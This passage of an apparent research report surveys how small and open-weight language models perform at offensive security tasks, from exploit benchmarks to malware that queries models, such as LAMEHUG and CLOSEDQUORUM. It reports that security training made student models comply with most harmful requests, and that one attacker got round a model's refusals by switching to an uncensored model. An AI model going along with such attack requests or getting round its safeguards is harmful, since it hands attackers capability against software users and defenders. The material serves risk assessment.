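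These figures can't be compared with other Cybench scores, because the questions are smaller and the step limit is so tight. The limit may also distort the ranking of models. In this test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 29.2% of the questions, while Alias Robotics' own 30-billion-parameter model answered 40.9%. This ranking is unlikely to reflect their general skill at security. The comparison between the 4-billion-parameter model and the model it was trained from is more trustworthy, since both worked under the same limit.

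### Triggering flaws in real programs

The flaws in CyberGym are accidents, whereas a puzzle's author makes sure that somebody can solve it. Half of the projects in CyberGym's tasks have more than about 387,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that human experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

The largest published attempt to teach this skill to small models came from a team of seven people in September 2026. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 164,269 sessions. About five-sixths of the sessions came from security and hardware tasks and the rest from ordinary programming. The students only imitated successful sessions and had no reinforcement learning afterwards. (The report on the project also describes ways of evading AI providers' restrictions.)

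All three models improved on the full set of 1,507 CyberGym tasks. One of the teachers, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 Flash, scored 70.74% with the same agent program. For the 35-billion-parameter student, the share of the gap recovered is therefore

(51.29 − 9.75) / (70.74 − 9.75) = 41.54 / 60.99 = 68%

| Student | Before | After | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.75% | 51.29% | 68% |
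| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.51% | 63.24% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.07% | 50.07% | 50% |

The students also had other teachers, so the last column only roughly shows how much they learned from DeepSeek-V4 Flash. They were further behind the best models. Kimi K3 scored 82.9% in the same tests, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 83.1% and 85.6%, according to their developers.

Training made the 35-billion-parameter model better at working out the right input before sending it to the verifier. To check whether its gain of more than 41 points came only from trying more inputs until one worked, Li and colleagues read complete sessions for 200 of the tasks, with help from two large models. The model submitted more than one input in 49 of those tasks before training and in 7 afterwards.

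A more serious doubt is that the students may have trained on some of the flaws in CyberGym, or on close relatives of them. CyberGym uses old, public flaws, and much of the training material also came from public records of old flaws. Any overlap would make the scores overstate what the students could do with an unfamiliar program. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in how well four large models did on flaws published before and after their training data ended. This suggests that general training on internet text did not greatly inflate the scores, but it is weak evidence about a student that has practised on thousands of similar tasks.

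Qwen3.8-27B scored 54.51% before any of this training, 3 points more than the older 35-billion-parameter model scored after training on 164,269 sessions. Qwen released the older model in April 2026 and the newer one in August, so someone who waited four months would have got a slightly better model for this task at no cost.

The two models differ in more than age. The newer one uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the older one uses only 3 billion. Qwen may also have included security tasks in the newer model's training. But the jump fits with the newer model's large lead over its predecessor of the same size on long software tasks. So the failure of the repair-trained models in 2025 doesn't mean that programming and attack skills are unrelated. Those models were trained on one narrow kind of repair, and a model that is better at long, varied work with computers may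 also be better at triggering flaws.

The team's models also improved at capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, though by less. On three CTF collections combined, scores rose by 13.00 points for the 35-billion-parameter model, 6.70 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 11.78 for the largest. The 27-billion-parameter model, which was the best before training, gained the least, as it had on CyberGym.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, gave similar training to a fourth Qwen model, a Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, which is far too large for a home computer. Its CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, with one hour for each task. Here too the student outscored a teacher that had received extra guidance while producing the training sessions. The teacher, GLM-5.2, scored 43.3% under the same time limit. Yang and colleagues took some of their training tasks from ARVO, the archive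 that supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws, so the gain may be overstated if they did not keep the training and test tasks fully separate.

Scores from the two projects are only loosely comparable. Li and colleagues allowed up to four hours for a task, and the agent program also makes a large difference. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% with a version of the program that cut off the oldest text when the model's working memory filled up, and 58.1% with a version that replaced the text with a summary. That 12.5-point difference is almost half the gain from all of the security training.

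CyberGym's tasks also include a description of the flaw, which is a large hint. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description from GPT-4.1, its success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. None of the training results above shows how well a small student would do if it had to find the flaw as well as trigger it.

### How much does the teacher add?

The attack studies above lack a control for what a student could have gained by practising on its own successful work, but a study of defensive work includes one. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), from the American standards agency NIST and two universities, planted 1,034 flaws in 80 real projects. It kept a flaw only if the project still passed its own tests and a proof of concept triggered the flaw. It then trained three of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models on sessions in which a teacher had repaired these flaws.

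The researchers ran the training twice, once with OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher and once with the largest of the three Gemma models. In the second run, the largest Gemma model therefore also learned from itself. The test was SEC-bench, in which models must repair 150 real flaws.

| Student | Before | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 E4B (the smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
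| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.0%. The largest student finished two repairs short of that, closing 92% of the original gap. When trained on its own successful sessions instead, the student gained 6.7 points, so the outside teacher accounts for the other 8.0 points of the 14.7-point improvement. The self-taught run is an imperfect control because the two teachers succeeded on different numbers of tasks, but it suggests that a little under half of the improvement would have happened without a stronger model.

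Size mattered a great deal on this test. With the same teacher, the 12-billion-parameter student recovered 12% of the gap and the smallest student 5%. GPT-5.4-mini was hardly a better teacher than Gemma 4 31B for the 12-billion-parameter student, and slightly worse for the smallest. The 12-billion-parameter student came much closer to GPT-5.4-mini on PatchEval, which has security repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go. It rose from 3.9% to 12.8%, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, though it is easier to catch up with a teacher on tasks that the teacher mostly fails.

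The choice of teacher also mattered in the Feyospace project. Li and colleagues report that small students learned reliably from the detailed reasoning of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Kimi K2.7. Stronger models, such as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, reason more tersely, and students below roughly 300 billion parameters did not learn reliably from their reasoning. After reading the failures, the team concluded that terse reasoning leaves out steps that a small model can't fill in, so it copies the short form without doing the thinking.

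The team gives no scores for this comparison, and the limit of 300 billion is only an impression from its own experiments, though it agrees with Ma's result for Kimi K3's traces in ordinary programming. If it holds more generally, models that fit on a desktop would learn from models a step behind the very best rather than directly from the best, as long as those slightly weaker models still explain their work at length.

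On 65 tasks that all the models could solve, the three Feyospace students wrote 13% to 18% less reasoning than before their training, even though their teachers' traces were much longer than their own had been. However, copies of the 35-billion-parameter student from partway through training sometimes repeated a fragment of text until they reached the length limit, or wrote that they would issue a command and then stopped without doing so. These failures had mostly disappeared by the end of training. They resemble the unfinished answers of the small models that were trained on too few contest solutions.

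### From a crash to an exploit

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, measure how far an agent gets beyond making a program crash. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages, with all of its normal protections switched on. The agent sees how the developers repaired the flaw. Automatic checks then record its progress through five stages:

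1. It gets the browser engine to run the flawed code.
2. It triggers the flaw.
3. It gains some control over memory inside the engine's protected area.
4. It reads or changes memory outside that area.
5. It takes over the program and, at best, runs commands of its own.

None of the three Feyospace models reached the last two stages on any flaw. Li and colleagues then trained a different model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters, using only the part of their material that dealt with complete exploits. Before this training, the model got no further than triggering flaws. Afterwards, the share of checks it passed rose from 12.96% to 19.05%, and it reached the third stage on two flaws, but it never got outside the protected area.

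Models that are neither small nor distilled also fail this way. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, all much better known than the Feyospace students. Most could trigger the flaws but stalled before the fourth stage. Only GPT-5.5 went further, on a single flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own commands on 18 of the 41 flaws. The Feyospace team's exploit training therefore did not remove a barrier that the best model of the time had already crossed.

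The Feyospace team trained its students on verified solutions to 1,601 exploit tasks, compared with tens of thousands of tasks about triggering flaws, so the students had less chance to learn to write exploits. The team is now training a model with about 300 billion parameters. In early runs it has produced complete exploit programs for several tasks, but the team has not yet confirmed that they work repeatedly. A model that size would not fit on a desktop computer, but it could teach a smaller model that would.

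### Training that weakens refusals

Security training can also change which requests a model carries out. Li and colleagues gave their students 500 harmful requests about malicious software, phishing and other kinds of attack, first as single messages and then in longer conversations in which another program adapted its approach as it went. They compared each student with its starting model in both settings, and the student complied more often in five of the six comparisons.

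The exception was the 27-billion-parameter student, whose compliance with single messages fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. The other two students' compliance rose from 8.2% to 12.0% and 10.0%. In the long conversations, the three students complied with 86.8%, 92.2% and 96.4% of the requests, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.0% for Claude Opus 5. The closed models also had their providers' filters, which an open model on a private computer doesn't have.

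The training material could have this effect without explicitly teaching the model to ignore rules. It was full of examples in which the assistant attacks software when asked, and the team added no safety training afterwards. The change may matter little to someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals anyway. It matters more to a company that adopts such a model for honest security work and assumes it is as cautious as the original.

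### One step of an intrusion

The clearest success for a very small model is in a narrower task called privilege escalation, which means gaining an administrator's rights from an ordinary user's account. Intruders who have broken into a computer often need to do this to go further. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to do it on practice Linux systems. The teacher was DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which had also taught the Feyospace students.

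The models attempted each of 12 practice scenarios ten times. An attempt succeeded if the model gained administrator rights within 20 rounds. A round is one response from the model and the commands in it. The costs below include failed attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.00414 |
| After imitating the teacher's sessions | 79.2% | $0.00269 |
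| After reinforcement learning as well | 93.3% | $0.00213 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 80.8% | about $0.012 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (teacher) | 99.2% | $0.00469 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.1759 |

Imitation alone closed 66% of the gap between the student and its teacher, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. The trained model also did better than a model nearly eight times its size. When it had only five rounds, it beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%, probably because it had practised this kind of task and could skip some of the exploring.

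Small models have improved a lot at this task. In *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters solved no privilege-escalation challenges without help, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 33% to 66%. One professional tester with seven years' experience solved about 75% of the scenarios that Normann and colleagues used, at about five minutes each, but worked under different limits and could use the internet.

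When the researchers tried three wordings of the instructions, the trained model's success rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%, while the untrained model's ranged from 21.7% to 42.1%. So part of what the trained model had learned was simply to start work properly however the request was worded.

Training the final model cost about $121. Each success then cost a fifth of a cent, compared with almost 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7, so the training pays for itself after

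$121.08 / ($0.1759 − $0.00213) ≈ 700 successes

The saving over the student's own teacher is much smaller, about a quarter of a cent per success, so it would take some 47,000 successes to recover the $121. The difference in memory is more important. The student needs 8 GB, which many home computers can spare, while the teacher's published files take up about 160 GB.

The trained model succeeded in all ten attempts on 11 of the 12 scenarios and in two of ten on the other, for an average of 93.3%. The scenario it usually failed was the only one to depend on a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training. Of the other 11, ten involved types that the model had practised, though with different programs, passwords and file locations, and the untrained model could already solve the eleventh.

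The student could handle new examples of a familiar weakness, so it had learned more than a list of answers, but it had not learned to deal with an unfamiliar weakness. In the failed attempts, it usually recognised the opportunity but could not use it to take control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.7 and the untrained Gemma 4 31B each succeeded in all ten attempts at the same scenario, which suggests that the small model lacked knowledge that larger ones had picked up in their basic training.

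That limits how well a score like 93.3% predicts an attacker's success, however closely practice systems resemble real ones. With the same success rates of 100% on familiar weaknesses and 20% on unfamiliar ones, the model would have scored 60% on a test split evenly between the two. But training costs little, and anyone who can build practice scenarios for another type of weakness can add them to the next student's training without a larger model or a better teacher.

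## How far do these scores carry over to real attacks?

Scores on practice systems carry over only partly to real attacks. The tests usually give the model a target and often the flaw to exploit, and nobody tries to stop it. Even so, in a 2026 experiment, a large open-weight model built working attacks on six current versions of Firefox with almost no human help. No small model has done anything comparable in a published test. In the best-documented real attack that used a small model, a short script could have done the same work.

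### What the tests leave out

An attacker must first choose a victim, learn what software it runs and decide which part of that software to examine. CyberGym and ExploitBench skip this stage because the researchers have already picked the program and the flaw. Scores also depend on how much the researchers tell the model. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article about a newer model's security scores, reports that GPT-4.1 scored 17.12% on CyberGym when given the most information, about five times its score without a description of the flaw.

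Crashing a program is also far from discovering a useful flaw. The same article reports that the CyberGym researchers' search for new flaws produced 759 crashes in already repaired versions of 60 projects. Only 35 of them still worked on the latest version, and these were caused by nine separate flaws that the developers didn't know about. Somebody therefore has to sort through about 84 crashes for each new flaw.

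Even the strongest models succeed less often at the next step, turning a proof of concept into an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test on 21 repaired flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Claude Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them but built only 8 exploits. The first proof of concept took 31 minutes, and the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours.

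An exploit that works in a test may still fail on a normal computer. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe a Firefox exploit, written by Claude Opus 4.6, that worked only in a test environment.

Most tests have no defenders either. On a real network, a failed attempt can raise an alert, and an alert can end the attack. Suppose a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and each failure has a chance q of raising an alarm that stops it. If the attempts are independent and the model keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before the alarm is

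p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The next table applies this to two imaginary models.

| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Weaker model (20% per attempt) | Stronger model (60% per attempt) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | 33% | 75% |

Without defenders, the weaker model is as likely to succeed as the stronger one if both can keep retrying. If half of all failures alert defenders, the stronger model is more than twice as likely to succeed. Cheap retries therefore help an attacker less inside a monitored network than tests without defenders suggest. They help more in searching a program's code for flaws, because that work happens on the attacker's own computer and raises no alarms.

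### Could small models have found Mythos's flaws?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations. The examples Anthropic showcased included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two free operating systems used mainly on servers and network equipment. Within days, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* argued that much of Mythos's ability was already widely available. Stanislav Fort, who wrote it, is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose product uses AI to find and repair flaws, so he had a commercial reason to say that customers don't need Mythos.

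Fort took the flawed FreeBSD function out of its project, explained what it was for and asked eight models to look for security problems. Each model answered a single request and had no tools. All eight found the flaw. He then asked about the OpenBSD code, where finding the mistake requires careful reasoning about very large numbers, and graded the answers from A to F.

After the post appeared, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested most of the models again on both the flawed and repaired versions, usually three times each. The models found the real flaw every time, but most of them also reported one in the repaired code.

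| Model | Parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | yes | 0 of 3 runs | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | about 1 trillion | yes | 0 of 3 | A− |
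| Codestral 2508 | not given | yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not given | yes | not tested | C+ |

Fort calls these models "small, cheap", but only the first three are clearly small. None of those three fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. The only model that did explain it fully, GPT-OSS-120B, uses just 5.1 billion parameters per token and is cheap to run, but it needs 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

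A third test used a short piece of harmless code that looks dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B correctly classified it as safe, while many larger closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. Fort concludes that security skill is "jagged", meaning that the best model changes from task to task and is often not the biggest. The three tests support this conclusion, though the harmless code comes from a well-known set of exercises that is almost certainly in the training data of large models. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

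The main objection is that Fort had already done the searching. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding one in a haystack. Fort had already acknowledged in the post that he showed the models the vulnerable function directly, often with a hint about what to consider, so he treats their results as an upper limit on how well they would do in an unaided search.

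The false alarms make the haystack worse. In the six models' 18 runs on the repaired code, 12 answers were wrong. Imagine a project with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model that catches every flaw but also raises a false alarm on two-thirds of the safe functions:

9,995 × 2/3 ≈ 6,663 false alarms for 5 real flaws

Fewer than one warning in 1,300 would be right. A freshly repaired function is unusually hard to judge because it looks almost exactly like the flawed one, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But even a rate of 1% would produce about 100 false warnings, or 20 for each real flaw.

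Fort replied that this is why the system around the model matters more than the model. He thinks other parts of the system should narrow down the code before the model sees it and check the warnings afterwards. Cheap models can then scan everything, while using an expensive model means guessing where to look. He adds that Anthropic's own set-up ranked files by how exposed they were to attack and checked automatically for crashes, so Mythos had help too. But Mythos still had to find the right function inside those files.

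In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort relies on the public record of who discovered which flaws. AISLE had found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, which a huge range of other software uses to transfer data, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The company also counts more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. Maintainers of those projects assigned the credits, so they don't depend on AISLE's own claims.

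But that record is weak evidence about small models, because AISLE used many models in this work, including Anthropic's, and Fort doesn't say which ones found which flaws. The company's marketing still links its record to small models. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites the eight-model test as evidence that the best security systems don't need the biggest models. A fairer test would put a small model and Mythos into the same system, give both a whole project, and count the confirmed flaws and the cost of finding them, which Fort's experiment was not designed to do.

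Building an exploit is a different task from finding a flaw. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans. None proposed the method Mythos used to get around a tight space limit, and nobody tested the alternatives they suggested. Fort accepts that Mythos may be much better at building exploits but considers this less important, because defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws.

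An attacker needs an exploit, but false alarms may trouble an attacker less than a maintainer who has to read every report. A program can test many suspected flaws automatically by checking whether an input causes a crash. The trained small models in the Feyospace project could trigger half or more of the flaws described to them. Nobody has yet shown how well a small model can both find flaws and trigger them when it starts from a whole project.

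### From published repairs to attacks on Firefox

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a more realistic test. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examined the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes fixes in the browser's source code before it releases the next version. It describes them as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out from the changed code what was wrong.

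Epoch gave this job to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the only guidance was an opening instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and combined them into an attack.

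The aim was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12.

This test removes several of the usual doubts. The software was current and had its normal protections, the model had to choose among many code changes, and a crash did not count as success. In one attempt, the model gained control over some of the browser's memory but still couldn't read the file. It diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added stages until the attack succeeded.

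But the six successes are not independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on the same separate, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make later attacks harder. The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on it. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

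The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. Someone who already had a working set-up would pay closer to $1,000. An attacker would still need to get people to visit the web page before they received the fix.

GLM-5.3's six successes out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's result, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better attacker. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox repairs. Those exploits ran the attacker's own commands, whereas the goal in Epoch's test was to read a file. Mythos Preview also had to work from specific repairs, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising one in each version.

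The model is also too large to count as small in this report. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* puts it at about 750 billion parameters, nearly 19 times the upper limit. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 375 GB, about as much memory as sixteen 24 GB graphics cards provide. The Firefox study shows what an attacker who can rent such hardware can do without an AI company's permission. It provides no direct evidence about a model on a home computer.

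The available evidence on smaller models suggests the opposite. None of the Feyospace student models got outside the browser engine's protected area on ExploitBench, but that test uses different flaws, so the comparison is rough.

Size may not be a fixed barrier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is better at security work than GLM-5.2 but no larger. The company built both on the same base model and attributes the improvement entirely to further training. It is not yet known how much the same kind of training could improve a model with 30 billion parameters.

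### Very small models after a break-in

Malware could carry the smallest models with it. It would then need no connection to an AI service, and it could write new code on each computer it reached. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is realistic yet, using seven open-weight models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters and no extra training.

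The models had to write two kinds of program that an intruder might want after a break-in, one that lists the files on a computer and a backdoor that lets the intruder return later. They wrote each in Python, which is very common in training data, and in Lua, which is much rarer. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts worked in the basic version of the test.

| Parameters | File listing, Python | File listing, Lua | Backdoor, Python | Backdoor, Lua |
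|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion | 72.2% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 81.2% | 0% | 19.2% | 0% |
| 360 million | 53.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 160 million (four models) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a single attempt, the best of these models listed the files in Python only 25% of the time and wrote a working backdoor 5% of the time. The differences among the three larger models in Python were too small to be reliable. In the most favourable setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded within five attempts 99% to 100% of the time on both tasks and in both languages, so the result depends heavily on the set-up.

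These tasks are easy compared with writing an exploit. Programmers have written programs that list files for decades, and every operating system comes with one. The test also checked the programs in an isolated environment and didn't measure whether security software would detect them. Hortea and colleagues conclude that models this small are not yet reliable enough to replace handwritten malware and still need too much computing power to be widely used in malware.

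Running a model on a victim's computer also makes the attacker easier to detect, because the model uses a lot of memory and keeps the processor busy, and monitoring software can notice both. Hortea and colleagues chose very small models partly for this reason. For now, a model small enough to hide inside malware is usually too weak to be much use there.

### LAMEHUG and the job a script could do

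Real malware has used a bigger model, but accessed it remotely. According to The Hacker News (2025), Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports on 10 July 2025 of emails that appeared to come from ministry officials. The emails went to government bodies from compromised accounts and contained malware that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. The agency's alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, links the attack with "a moderate level of confidence" to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

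LAMEHUG was malware disguised as a harmless program, such as an image generator. In the background, it sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight code model that many of the distillation experiments also started from, and ran the Windows commands the model returned on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first case Google had seen of malware querying a language model in a live operation.

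The model is small by this report's definition, but LAMEHUG didn't run it locally. It reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, probably with stolen access credentials. One likely reason is that 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB of memory even at 4 bits each, more than many office computers can spare. Hugging Face could therefore have cut the attackers off, or a victim's network could have blocked the connection, and neither would have stopped a model running locally.

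The model contributed little. LAMEHUG prompted it for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents from the usual folders. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting the malware, lists the resulting commands, which use standard Windows tools to report on the system and its running programs, then copy files. The attackers wrote the prompts into the malware in advance, so they could have run them once before the attack and put the resulting commands in an ordinary script.

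That script might even have been more dependable. LAMEHUG ran whatever commands the model returned without checking them, so a wrong answer would have spoiled the theft. Using a model may have helped the attackers avoid detection, because the commands did not appear in the file and could differ slightly each time, which makes them harder for a scanner to recognise. But the commands still had to run, and Splunk's guide recommends watching for that behaviour.

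### A research prototype and poisoned model files

A second case from 2025 was a research prototype rather than an attack, although it looked more alarming at first. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and named it PromptLock. Researchers at New York University's engineering school had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. ESET learned that it was a prototype two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*.

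The mistake happened because the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the prototype didn't work outside the laboratory.

Models had a bigger role in PromptLock than in LAMEHUG. Its developers ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on their own hardware to write the code for each stage of the attack while it was under way. The smaller model fits on a good desktop computer, but Hortea and colleagues consider both too demanding to run unnoticed on a victim's machine. The models did replace a programmer, but criminals have long been able to buy or copy finished ransomware, so saving them programming work doesn't necessarily give them a new ability.

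Small models have also harmed people by carrying malware rather than by attacking software. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. The main campaign hid a program for controlling Windows computers inside files that people download to run a model at home.

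The number of infected computers is probably lower than the title suggests, because one person can download a file several times and someone still had to unpack the hidden program. The models were bait, and any popular kind of download could have carried the program. The people at risk were those who wanted a private model.

### Where a model adds something

A model becomes useful when a script isn't enough because the next step depends on something the script's author couldn't foresee, such as the contents of a picture or a folder of unfamiliar documents.

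*Living off the Local Model* (Lucas, 2026) demonstrates a simulated attack using Gemini Nano, the small model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser for tasks such as summarising text. On a computer that the attacker had already broken into, the model read a password from a webcam image. The attack then used the password to open an encrypted archive and had the model sort through the contents and set aside a secret key for theft, all without any action by the user.

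A fixed script could have copied every file, but it couldn't have read the password in the picture or judged which documents mattered. The attacker also doesn't have to hide a large file on the victim's computer, because the browser's model is already there and signed by Google. The model runs on the device, so network monitoring doesn't detect its work. This was a research demonstration, and the model did not break into the computer in the first place.

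Malware can also use a model to choose its next step. In September 2026, the security company Cisco Talos described CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), it asks up to four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, what to do next and takes the action with the most votes, so the attacker doesn't need to give further orders.

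Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The publicly distributed version contained dummy credentials, so the company's researchers could read the decision process in the code but never saw the whole system run. The models choose from a short list of actions that the malware's author wrote, and a fixed set of rules might do nearly as well on a typical computer. The short list may also make the task easy enough that a small local model could replace the commercial ones.

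Most of the AI use that investigators have documented takes place earlier, while attackers are preparing. For *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), Cisco Talos collected records of real attackers' conversations with AI tools. The attackers used the tools to write malware, run larger criminal campaigns and search for flaws. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. Skilled attackers got far more out of the same tools. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

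The tools in those records were mainly large cloud models, used through products such as Claude Code and Cursor. Google's reports are similar. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google found malware that requests code from Google's Gemini models while running. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards AI use on an "industrial scale". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) found interest in GLM-5.2, an open model that is also large, on Russian-language forums, but this was talk rather than documented attacks.

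However, investigators are much more likely to notice a cloud model than a local one. Google can see the requests that reach Gemini, and Talos worked from logs that cloud-based tools had left on attackers' computers. Someone who runs a small model on their own computer sends nothing to a provider. Investigators could identify the model LAMEHUG used partly because LAMEHUG had to call an outside service. A flaw that an attacker finds with a local model carries no sign of how it was found.

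## How quickly does attack capability reach models that anyone can run?

In most of the tests from 2026, the best open-weight models reach a given level of attack skill about four to seven months after the best closed models. But all of these open models are far too large to run on a home computer. Small models trail the closed ones by about a year on general tests. No small model has yet matched the closed ones on the hardest security work, which is building a complete exploit for a well-protected program.

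### Turning scores into months

To convert test scores into a time lag, researchers commonly pick a score and find the dates on which a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. If a closed model first scores 60% on 1 February and an open one does so on 1 July, the lag at that score is five months. Researchers repeat this for several scores or tests and average the results.

The answer depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested several 2025 models on Cybench, the collection of professional hacking puzzles, and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws in real software. The release dates in the table come from Epoch AI.

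| Model | Released | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 22 May 2025 | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS (open) | 5 August 2025 | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 6 November 2025 | 40.0% | 50.5% |

GPT-OSS overtook Opus 4 on Cybench two and a half months after Opus 4's release. On CVE-Bench, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2 Thinking both fell far short, so the open models in this comparison had still not matched Opus 4 on that test after five and a half months. The two open models also rank in opposite order on the two tests.

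Open models had not yet caught up on CVE-Bench. Averages usually leave such cases out because nobody knows yet how long the lag will last, so a published lag covers only what open models can already do. It measures how long ago closed models were as capable as today's open ones. Open models could take longer than that to match today's closed models if the closed models have recently made a big jump.

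### A narrower gap in July 2026

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of the lag in attack skill, using its 70 narrow tasks and the 32-step corporate network. Of the narrow tasks, 18 suited a technically minded novice, 25 someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

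GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

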